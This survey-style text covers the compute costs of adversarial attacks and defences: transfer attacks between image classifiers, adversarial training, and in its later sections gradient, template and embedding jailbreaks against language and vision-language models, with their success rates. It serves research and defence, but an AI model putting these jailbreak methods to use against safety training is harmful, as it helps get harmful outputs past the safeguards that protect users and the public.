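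When an expert has to do the work, she does it only once per defence, and other attackers can then reuse her code. Much of the work also carries over to new defences. BPDA and EOT date from 2018 or earlier. Published attack papers now typically break around ten defences at a time, because researchers no longer regard breaking just one as a contribution.

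## Attacks carried over from a surrogate model

Most of the attacks described so far need the target's gradients or its answers to many queries, but a transfer attack needs neither. The attacker uses the gradients of a surrogate, a model whose weights she has, to find an image that fools the surrogate. She then submits that image to the target in the hope that it makes the same mistake.

### What the procedure costs

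For common image tasks, the attacker can download a trained surrogate. If none suits the task, she can train one on similar data or on inputs labelled by the target model.

The attack takes little computation. Ten gradient steps against four image networks at once take 40 forward and 40 backward passes. By the usual counts for the four networks in the 2026 benchmark described below, that is roughly a trillion FLOPs, which a gaming graphics card can do in well under a second. A universal perturbation, which fools a model on many different images, spreads even this computation across those images. The attacker sends the target only one image. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) point out in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* that an owner can keep a model's weights secret and limit how many queries it answers, but that neither measure stops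 an attack that needs one submission.

An attacker who uses a surrogate can't test an image on the target before submitting it, so she can't be sure it will work. If 65% of her images fool the target, she needs about 1.5 images on average for one success, and if 20% do, she needs five. A spammer can easily send the extra images, but the failure rate is a serious problem for someone who gets only one attempt with a particular picture.

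### Early demonstrations

Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that many of their adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on a separate part of the data. That same year, Biggio and colleagues attacked malware detectors using surrogates trained on a small sample of files.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) attacked digit classifiers that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's commercial machine-learning platforms. They sent each classifier 800 queries and trained a surrogate on the answers. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96% of the adversarial examples made on the surrogate, and Google's mislabelled 89%. They used the queries only to train the surrogate, so attacking more images did not require more queries.

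Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied transfer between ImageNet networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Untargeted examples transferred readily, but targeted ones almost never produced the chosen label on another network. They improved targeted transfer by attacking several surrogates at once, and also fooled Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know.

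### Aligned gradients and spare budget

The simplest explanation of transfer is that different models have similar gradients. If c is the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, a short step along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by c times as much as a step of the same length along the target's own gradient.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost at right angles, so c was close to zero. The explanation could still hold because the attacker usually has budget to spare. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found with food images that changing each pixel value by less than one brightness step can be enough to fool an undefended ResNet50. A budget of 16/255, common in transfer research, allows 16 steps. If the loss were linear over that distance, a cosine similarity of about 0.06 would be enough.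 Two random directions in a 224 by 224 image typically have a similarity of about 0.003, so the gradients need to be more similar than random directions but can still be almost at right angles. With a budget of 4/255, the required similarity rises to 0.25.

Using several surrogates helps because averaging their gradients partly cancels the components specific to each model. If any two models' gradients have a similarity of 0.05, all of it due to one common component, the average gradient of four surrogates has a similarity of 0.09 to a fifth model's gradient, and the average of a very large number has a similarity of 0.22.

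Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved a bound that combines gradient similarity with smoothness. Take two models F and G, and call an attack transferred if both label the original image correctly and both label the attacked one wrongly. Under an L2 budget ε, the probability of this is at most

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on clean images, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives to any wrong label on a clean image. B is the maximum length of a loss gradient, S is the maximum cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, and β is the most a gradient can change per unit of distance. The bound assumes that B and β are finite and that the denominator is positive.

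The square root comes from the angle θ between the two models' gradients. A single perturbation has to raise the loss of both models, and the best compromise lies halfway between their gradients. At least one model's gradient is therefore θ/2 or more away from the perturbation, and the cosine of θ/2 is √((1 + S)/2). That model's loss for the correct label can rise by at most εB√((1 + S)/2), plus βε²/2 for curvature. Its loss for a wrong label can fall by at most εB + βε²/2. For the two losses to meet, the model's loss on the clean image must already be at least as large as the denominator, which is rare for a model with a low average loss.

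With average clean losses of 0.05, ℓ_min = 3, εB = 1.2 and βε² = 0.2, the bound is 25% if the gradients can align perfectly and 13% if they are always at right angles. Raising βε² to 0.5 increases the bound for right-angled gradients to 22%. Dissimilar gradients therefore protect the target only if both loss surfaces are also smooth. Yang and colleagues used this result to train groups of models that rarely share adversarial examples.

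The bound gives no information about most networks in use. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 6. The ordinary Swin Transformer measured by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had an average gradient length of 28.7, so εB is well over 100, far above any plausible ℓ_min. Their adversarially trained version has a short enough gradient, but βε² is still about 28 despite its small curvature.

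### Shared directions and shared features

Gradient similarity describes transfer but doesn't explain why separately trained models should have anything in common. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues looked for many perpendicular directions in which the same image could be changed to fool a model. They found about 25 on average, and two models often shared a large part of the space these directions span. Some overlap is likely because there are so many ways to fool each model.

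In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced the overlap between models' weaknesses to the data. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network gave it a randomly chosen label, then relabelled the image to match, so a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly. When they instead gave each class its own fixed wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7%.

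The new network could only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that predict the label, even though people don't notice them. Any network trained on similar data is likely to learn the same patterns, so an attack that alters them should carry over. But this doesn't explain every adversarial example. In a 2019 response, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that didn't transfer and were useless for training a new network.

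### The 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested over a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. The target models included two transformers (ViT and Swin), an adversarially trained network, and a classifier behind the purifier DiffPure. The table gives the share of images that each model mislabelled.

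| Attack | Surrogate | On the surrogate | Swin | ViT | Adversarially trained | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ResNet-50 | 49.2% | 19.4% | 11.9% | 40.0% | 15.8% |
| Ten plain steps | ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 28.1% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| Ten steps with momentum | Four convolutional networks | over 99% | 65.3% | 32.2% | 43.4% | 20.6% |
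| MEF, which seeks flat regions | ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 88.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS, which randomises the input | ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 96.3% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 88.9% |

Using four surrogates instead of one more than doubled the success rate on both transformers. This is consistent with the idea that averaging cancels out what is specific to each surrogate.

The 43.4% success rate on the adversarially trained network is misleading because the benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, even on images the network would have got wrong anyway, and gives no error rate without an attack. The weakest attack in the study scored 38.4% on this network, so the four-surrogate attack may have added only about five points. Fenaux and colleagues subtracted ordinary errors and found a similarly small effect. The best of their nine attacks with undefended surrogates added 4.6 points of error to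 defended CIFAR-10 models and 3.7 points to defended ImageNet models.

Ten plain gradient steps succeed twice as often as FGSM on the ResNet-50 surrogate, but they transfer less often to other networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the extra steps exploit details of ResNet-50 that other networks lack. Momentum reduces the problem by carrying earlier gradients into each new step.

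MEF searches for adversarial examples whose neighbours also have a high loss. If another model's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, an image on a narrow peak may miss the corresponding peak, while one on a broad plateau stays on it. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure flatness both by the largest change in the attacker's loss within a small radius of the adversarial example and by the radius times the largest gradient magnitude there. They prove that a weighted average of the two limits how much the attack can weaken anywhere within that radius, but the proof only covers images on the same surrogate. To extend the result to a different model, they apply a theorem about how trained models generalise to new data, treating the surrogate like training data and the target like test data. That analogy is the weakest part of the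 argument, but MEF's results suggest that flatness does help attacks transfer.

MEF and OPS both take more computation than ten plain steps because they compute gradients at several altered copies of the image in each step. Wang, Ge and colleagues urge researchers to report this extra computation. They also found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones that the newer attacks' creators had left out of their comparisons.

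### Whether robust models make better surrogates

An attacker who can choose a surrogate might prefer an adversarially trained one. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that attacks built on such surrogates transfer better to every kind of target. But Fenaux and colleagues found that they transfer better only to defended targets, and that among defended models the degree of robustness made no difference.

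Awad and colleagues used four small network designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Their attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged over 20 brightness levels of the image, and takes about seven times as long as 20-step PGD. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on 181 models, and took most of the defended models from published research. The table compares the ImageNet results. Better transfer means lower numbers in the first column of figures and higher numbers in the second.

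| Surrogate and target | Awad and colleagues: accuracy left at 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues: error added at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, against ordinary | 32.9% | 33.2 points |
| Robust, against ordinary | 26.6% | 8.2 points |
| Ordinary, against robust | 48.1% | 1.7 points |
| Robust, against robust | 13.2% | 4.2 points |

The studies agree about robust targets but conflict about ordinary ones. One likely reason for the conflict is the size of the perturbation allowed. The robust surrogates of Awad and colleagues responded to large parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while the ordinary ones responded to feather texture and background. An attacker who can change each pixel by 16 brightness steps may be able to disrupt large features that every model uses. An attacker limited to four steps may do better by exploiting the faint patterns that ordinary networks share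 and robust ones have learned not to use.

The degree of robustness could also matter. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against perturbations of only 2/255, and ordinary white-box PGD at 5/255 reduced the models' accuracy to between 3% and 13%. Such mildly robust models may still respond to some of the patterns that ordinary networks use. LGV, one of the nine attacks in the study by Fenaux and colleagues, retrains its surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking. Starting from a defended surrogate, it raised the error of ordinary ImageNet targets by 31 percentage points, far more than the other eight attacks did. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the retraining removes the surrogate's robustness.

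A third study, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), has results at both budgets. At 16/255, PGD attacks made on a robust Swin Transformer fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50. At 4/255, attacks made on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time. The drop from 78.5% to 5.6% fits the explanation from budget, but the surrogate changed too. A clean test would keep the surrogate and target fixed and vary only the budget.

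The claim that the degree of robustness makes no difference rests on less evidence than the size of the study suggests. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. For each attack, they correlated the robustness of these ten surrogates with their success against the other defended models. The correlations fell between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

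Tests with ordinary surrogates understate the danger to a robust model. On CIFAR-10, the largest increase in error that any attack caused in defended targets was 4.6 percentage points with an undefended surrogate and 17.2 with a defended one. Hiding whether a model has a defence helps the defender little. Fenaux and colleagues treat the choice of models as a game in which the attacker tries to match her surrogate to the target. For one attack on ImageNet, the defender's best secret strategy is to use an undefended model 21.5% of the time, which lowers the error rate from 36.4% to 36.1%. Across all attacks and both datasets, secrecy lowered the error rate by at most about one percentage point.

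### How far the success rates depend on the protocol

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the usual protocol overstates how well attacks transfer. They kept only images that every model classified correctly before the attack, and varied the attack's budget and goal. The table gives average success rates for attacks transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three other ordinary networks (ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin).

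| Goal and budget | PGD | Best of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label, 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Chosen label, 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Chosen label, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

They suggest that a 16/255 perturbation may simply damage the image enough to confuse any network. The PGD results are evidence against this being the main cause, because PGD had the same budget as the best attack but fooled the other networks far less often. Transfer rates should also drop at smaller budgets if models share only part of their gradients, because the attacker has less room to make up for poor alignment. The results show that a transfer rate means little without its budget. Even with the same budget and surrogate, OPS fooled a Swin Transformer on 96% of images in the benchmark but 67% here, with a different selection of images and probably different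 trained weights.

Forcing a chosen label is much harder than causing any error. When Wang, Ge and colleagues gave their momentum attack a target label and 300 steps instead of ten, it succeeded on 0.9% of images against Swin and on none against ViT, using the same four surrogates. A better method, L2T, learns how to transform the image at each step. With only ResNet-50 as a surrogate, it forced the chosen label 84% of the time on Swin and 42% on ViT, but only 0.2% on the adversarially trained network. The 11.7% in the table above may be low partly because those attacks had only ten steps.

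Differences in architecture reduce transfer too. In the benchmark, momentum attacks using a ResNet-50 surrogate succeeded 58% of the time on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 15% of the time on ViT. A difference in training can matter more. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues used PGD at 4/255 to attack an ordinary ResNet-50, only 0.4% of the resulting images fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Attacks transferred better between robust classifiers, but PGD still succeeded only 5.8% of the time on average, about a fifth of its success rate on the surrogates themselves.

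Attacks transfer much better between purifiers. In the same study, attacks built on a surrogate purifier with just three denoising steps succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at 4/255 against eight purifiers, including blurring, JPEG compression and DiffPure. Each attack took 40 steps and averaged over five random draws per step. In the units used earlier for purification, that is about 1,600 per image, compared with 808,000 for a direct attack on a 100-step purifier. However, every system had the same ordinary ResNet-50 behind its purifier, and the attacker had that network's weights. The success rate therefore applies to someone who knows the classifier and has to guess only the purifier.

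### Vision-language models

Some attacks transfer between vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and answer in text. Wang, Ge and colleagues describe several that disturb the shared representation of images and words that many such models use. Images meant to make a model comply with harmful requests have transferred less well, although text strings with the same purpose have transferred between language models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images against one or several of over 40 open models. The images worked on the models used to make them but almost never on any other, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model.

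"Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models" reports partial transfer only between nearly identical models, such as successive checkpoints from one training run. Attacking a larger group of models very similar to the target improved transfer. The attacker's goal probably explains part of why these jailbreaks transfer less well than attacks that spoil an image description. Any wrong description counts as a success, but a jailbreak must produce a long and specific reply to a harmful request, which makes it closer to a targeted attack.

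## Text inputs, where gradient attacks cost more

An attacker can't change a word slightly, as she can a pixel value, because a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of 30,000 to 150,000. In the best-studied attack, the jailbreak, the attacker wants the model to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. She can use the gradient to pick promising token changes, but she has to run the model on many of them to find out which ones work. Each step therefore takes dozens of times as much computation as a step of PGD, and attacks that use no gradients can take less computation than gradient attacks.

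### Why the gradient mispredicts a token swap

The model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and the rest of the computation is differentiable. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding e at one position, replacing that token with one whose embedding is e′ should change the loss by about g · (e′ − e). One backward pass gives this prediction for every token at every position. For 20 tokens of added text and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are 600,000 possible swaps.

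The prediction is accurate only for small changes in the embedding, and swapping tokens usually makes a larger one. Suppose each embedding is a single number e, the current token's embedding is 0, and the attacker wants to lower the loss, 2 − e + e²/2. The slope at 0 is −1.

| Replacement token | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| At 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| At 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
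| At 3 | −3 | +1.5 |

Following the gradient leads the attacker to the token at 3, which increases the loss. PGD would avoid this mistake by approaching the minimum at 1 in short steps. The token attacker can't do this because there are no positions between tokens, so she has to test the candidates. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make models malfunction, reduces the error by searching only among tokens close to the current one.

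The attacker could also run PGD on the embeddings and convert the result to tokens at the end. But the optimised embeddings don't match any real tokens, and the nearest tokens may not have the same effect. If the change is small, the nearest token may even be the original one. *The Attacker Moves Second* calls gradient attacks on text brittle because of this conversion, and uses such an attack against only one of the 12 defences it tests.

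### What one step takes

The standard method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds a suffix of tokens to the request and changes one token per step to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A backward pass produces a shortlist of promising replacements for each position. The attack then samples candidates from these shortlists, runs the model on each and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

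*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 candidates per GCG step. It counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so each step takes the equivalent of three forward passes for the gradient and one for each candidate, or 131 in total. A PGD step on the same model would take three, so a GCG step takes about 44 times as much computation. With the 512 candidates of the original GCG settings, it takes about 170 times as much.

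Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* that one candidate would be enough if the gradient predicted swaps accurately. They compare the problem to a transfer attack, where the surrogate's gradient is also a rough guide to the target's loss, and borrow two corrections from that field. One halves the part of the gradient that flows through the model's processing blocks and keeps the part that flows through the shortcuts around them. In most blocks the two parts pointed in conflicting directions, and the shortcuts had far more influence on the loss. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests, with times for one V100 graphics card.

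| Attack | Candidates per step | Success rate | Time per suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, original settings | 512 | 44% | 85 minutes |
| GCG, fewer candidates | 20 | 38% | 3 minutes |
| GCG, both corrections | 20 | 68% | 3 minutes |

Testing about 25 times as many candidates raised the success rate by six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance with only 100 requests. Correcting the gradient raised it by 30 points and took no noticeable extra time.

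### Gradients against templates at equal compute

Most studies of jailbreaks limit the number of steps or queries, which treats a GCG step and a single question to the model as equally expensive. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted FLOPs instead. They compared three attacks:

- GCG, with a suffix of 20 tokens.
- PAIR, in which a second language model with 7 billion parameters rewrites the request after each refusal.
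- JailBroken, which puts the request into a template picked at random from eight fixed types, such as role-play or an encoding.

Each attack ran for at most ten steps per request and stopped as soon as another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judged it successful. The researchers repeated every test with ten random seeds. The nine models they attacked directly included three sizes of Qwen2.5 and four training stages of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3: the base model, then the versions after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RLVR).

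The table covers the 200 requests in HarmBench, a public test set. It shows the average computation per request, in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs), by the time half the requests had succeeded. The success rate after ten steps is in brackets.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
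| Qwen2.5, 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Tulu 3, base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, SFT | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3, 4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3, 4B, extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

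Templates needed the least computation on every model, and GCG never needed less than PAIR. On the 7B model, GCG took 18 times as much computation as the templates. The ranking was nearly the same on a second test set, JailbreakBench, although the two sets share some requests.

GCG needed 20 times as much computation on the 7B model as on the 0.5B one, mostly because each pass through the larger model takes about 14 times as many FLOPs. The owner's computation per reply rises by the same factor of 14, so scale gives the owner only a small advantage over this attack. Against the templates, scale puts the owner at a disadvantage, because the total computation for that attack rose only 2.8-fold.

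Most of the compute in the template totals goes to judging. A reply from the 0.5B model takes at most about 0.3 of the 8.2 TFLOPs, and the judge takes nearly all the rest. Without the judge, the gap between GCG and the templates would therefore be even larger in relative terms. The absolute figures are also doubtful. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the judge's input as about 2,000 tokens, which by their own formula would take some 30 TFLOPs, more than several of the totals in the table. The ranking should still hold, because all three attacks use the same judge.

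In the last two rows, extra safety training reduced the success of PAIR but nearly doubled that of GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the model had trained on attacks in natural language, while GCG produces strings unlike those attacks. This could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable to it.

Even GCG, the attack that needed more compute, took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request.

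### What the ten-step limit hides

A GCG step changes one token, so ten steps can replace at most half of a 20-token suffix. On the 0.5B model, one step takes 10 to 16 TFLOPs, excluding the reply and the judging, so the 20 TFLOPs in the table cover roughly one step. On the 7B model, 400 TFLOPs are enough for two or three. Half the requests therefore succeeded after the gradient had changed only a few tokens, and the comparison mainly measures the compute needed to start each attack against models that are easy to break.

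In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran GCG for longer. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 50 randomly sampled replies was harmful.

| Model | After 5 steps | After 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 44% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46% | 79% |
| Llama 2, 7B, trained to recover after starting to comply | 4% | 52% |
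| Llama 3, 8B, with the "circuit breakers" defence | 7% | 11% |

On the third model, ten steps may have been too few to tell a slow attack from a failed one. Researchers who develop these attacks allow far more computation. *Claudini* used a coding agent to improve such optimisers at fixed compute, and its final tests gave each attack at least 10^17 FLOPs, which is at least 250 times the 400 TFLOPs above.

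A longer limit would not make GCG more efficient on the models where it had already reached 50%. It could change the result on models that resist all eight templates, because GCG can keep lowering the loss after an attacker has tried every template.

Some of the benefit of extra attempts comes from chance rather than optimisation. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on a later try. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one GCG step takes as much computation as sampling 92 replies of 256 tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 50 replies to the unaltered requests produced a harmful answer 46% of the time, the same as sampling 50 replies after five GCG steps. A thousand replies raised this to 65%.

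The gradient attack worked better with a loss that makes the first token of the reply less predictable. With that loss, five steps and 50 replies succeeded 64% of the time, using about half the computation needed to generate a thousand replies. Of the five attacks in the study, only GCG consistently improved its prompts as it ran, though PAIR improved them to a lesser extent. The gradient therefore does contain useful information about text, but extracting it takes many forward passes.

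### Suffixes carried over to other models

An attacker can reduce this computation by optimising the suffix on a small surrogate model. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this, then tested the suffixes on Qwen3-8B as a stand-in for a model with secret weights. The attack succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success levelled off after the first few steps, so further optimisation on the surrogate would probably have added little.

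The paper is inconsistent about which surrogate it used. The description of the experiment names the 8B DPO version of Tulu 3, but the results and figure captions name the 0.5B Qwen2.5. The reported efficiency fits the smaller model. At 0.0049 units of success per TFLOP and a success rate of no more than 15%, each request would have taken at most about 31 TFLOPs, while a single GCG step on an 8B surrogate would take over 160. The transfer was therefore probably between models from the same developer, which may have made it easier. The study also gives no success rate for Qwen3-8B without a suffix, so some of the 15% may not be due to the optimisation.

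Older results showed higher success rates. Li and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat to work on many requests, then tried them on the commercial model GPT-3.5-Turbo. Over ten runs, ordinary GCG succeeded 38% of the time on average, and the corrected version 45%. Individual runs of the corrected version ranged from 35% to 81%, so an attacker who does several runs and tests each suffix may do much better than the average.

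### Embeddings and images

Attacks on text need much less computation when the attacker can change the embeddings directly. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) used sign steps like those of PGD on all the attacked embeddings at once, with no limit on the size of the change. They got Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the agreeable opening they wanted for every harmful request in their test set, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. By the accounting above, that is about a fifth of the computation in one 128-candidate GCG step. However, an agreeable opening doesn't guarantee a useful answer, and some replies went on to repeat the same phrase.

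The attack is less effective when the embeddings may change only a little. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) attacked three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, with a fixed limit on how much the embeddings could change. FGSM succeeded on 13% to 25% of HarmBench requests, depending on the model, and ten steps of PGD succeeded on 36% to 72%. The ten-step attack took about two seconds or less per request.

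They also replaced the backward pass with a linear formula, fitted in advance to real gradients, that predicts the gradient from the model's internal values partway through the forward pass. On Qwen3-4B, this nearly halved FGSM's success rate, from 12.6% to 6.8%, but produced about 12 times as many attacks per second, so successes per second rose more than sixfold. Attacks that took ten steps with predicted gradients succeeded only 3.9% of the time, so the formula seems too crude to guide a longer search. It also has to be refitted for each model and type of request.

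Defenders can use the same access. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) adjusts embeddings to make replies safer. On five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, it typically needed no more than two gradient steps to remove nearly all the replies that a safety check had flagged. Others use embedding attacks in adversarial training, because searching over tokens takes too much computation to repeat throughout training.

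Embedding attacks mainly threaten models whose weights anyone can download. Commercial services accept text and convert it to embeddings themselves. Different models also have different embedding spaces, so a change made for one model can't be copied directly to another.

Images don't have the first of these limitations, since many services accept them and their pixel values can change almost continuously. Schwinn and colleagues report that Nicholas Carlini and others had broken the safety training of models that accept images by changing the pixels, while the text attacks available then had little success. The attacker still needs the target's gradients, though, because image jailbreaks rarely transfer.

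## What adversarial training costs the defender

In adversarial training, a defender attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images, rather than hiding the gradient. It was one of the few defences that kept their reported robustness when Athalye and colleagues tested them. The defender has to run far more attacks than any one attacker.

### The min-max objective

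Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the training data small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each example's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the defender approximates it with PGD. Each update of the weights has three stages:

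1. Take a batch of training images and give each one a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Run K steps of PGD on the images while the weights stay fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the attacked images with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower that loss.

The attack has to run again at every update, because a perturbation that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

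Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the weight update takes one more of each. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore put the computation at roughly K + 1 times that of ordinary training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With K = 7 and 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, the defender needs

50,000 × 200 × (7 + 1) = 80 million

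forward-backward passes, compared with 10 million for ordinary training. An attack on one image with 100 steps and 10 restarts takes 1,000.

The factor K + 1 overstates the FLOPs. An attack step takes about as much computation as two forward passes, and a weight update about as much as three, so K = 7 multiplies the total by 17/3, or about 5.7, not 8. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the equivalent of 27 forward passes per image for a common version with ten attack steps, nine times the figure for ordinary training. PGD takes 20 of the 27, and the other seven go on TRADES, a loss that penalises both errors on the clean image and any change in the network's output under attack.

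Measured times agree with these counts. Shafahi and colleagues report that training a CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes normally and 5,418 minutes against seven-step PGD, 6.9 times as long.

### One payment against many

The 80 million passes equal 80,000 attacks of 1,000 passes each. The defender runs them once, while attackers must run new passes for every image. If a model faces more than 80,000 such attacks during its lifetime, the attackers will have used more computation in total than the defender. Unlike a purifier, adversarial training adds no computation when the model classifies an image.

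But most successful attacks need far fewer than 1,000 passes. The seven-step network in the comparison by Shafahi and colleagues classified 87.25% of clean images correctly, and 45.84% after a 20-step PGD attack. The attack therefore succeeded on 47% of the images the network had classified correctly. An attacker who can use any image needs about 42 passes per success on average.

An attacker who has to use one particular image is less likely to succeed than one who can choose among images. Under attack, the model still correctly classified more than half of the images it had originally classified correctly, and running PGD for 100 steps lowered accuracy only to 45.29%.

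Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The ordinary network classified 95.01% of them correctly, almost eight percentage points more than the adversarially trained one.

### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues reduced the computation by using one backward pass to get both the weight gradients and the input gradient, then updating the weights and the perturbation together. This works because computing the weight gradients already includes most of the computation needed for the input gradient.

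The method takes only one attack step per image in each update. To build a stronger attack, it trains on the same batch m times in a row, improving the perturbation each time, and then uses that perturbation as the starting point for the next batch. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The attack is 20-step PGD with ten restarts.

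| Training | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 minutes |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.41% | 816 minutes |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 40.73% | 800 minutes |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 minutes |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 45.94% | 785 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 minutes |

When free training repeated each batch eight times (m = 8), it matched the robustness of PGD training in about a seventh of the time, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. Repeating each batch more often lowers clean accuracy further, because the network makes fewer passes through the dataset.

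The reduction in computation mattered most for ImageNet, where earlier groups had used 53 or 128 graphics cards for adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues used four cards for two days and reached 40% accuracy against PGD attacks.

### Training against a single step

In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to FGSM, which researchers had dismissed as too weak for adversarial training. They started each attack from a random point within the budget and took a single step of 1.25ε, so each image needed two forward-backward passes, one for the attack and one to update the weights. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes on one graphics card. The original PGD training code of Mądry and colleagues would have taken 4,966 minutes on the same hardware.

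Most of this 780-fold saving comes from changes Wong and colleagues made besides the attack. They used a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which lets training finish in far fewer epochs. They gave the other two methods the same improvements and measured how long each took to reach 45%. The pass counts below follow from the number of epochs.

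| Training | Epochs | Passes per image in each epoch | Total passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 10 | 8 | 4 million | 17.5 minutes |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 1 | 4 million | 17.4 minutes |
| Single step | 15 | 2 | 1.5 million | 6.3 minutes |

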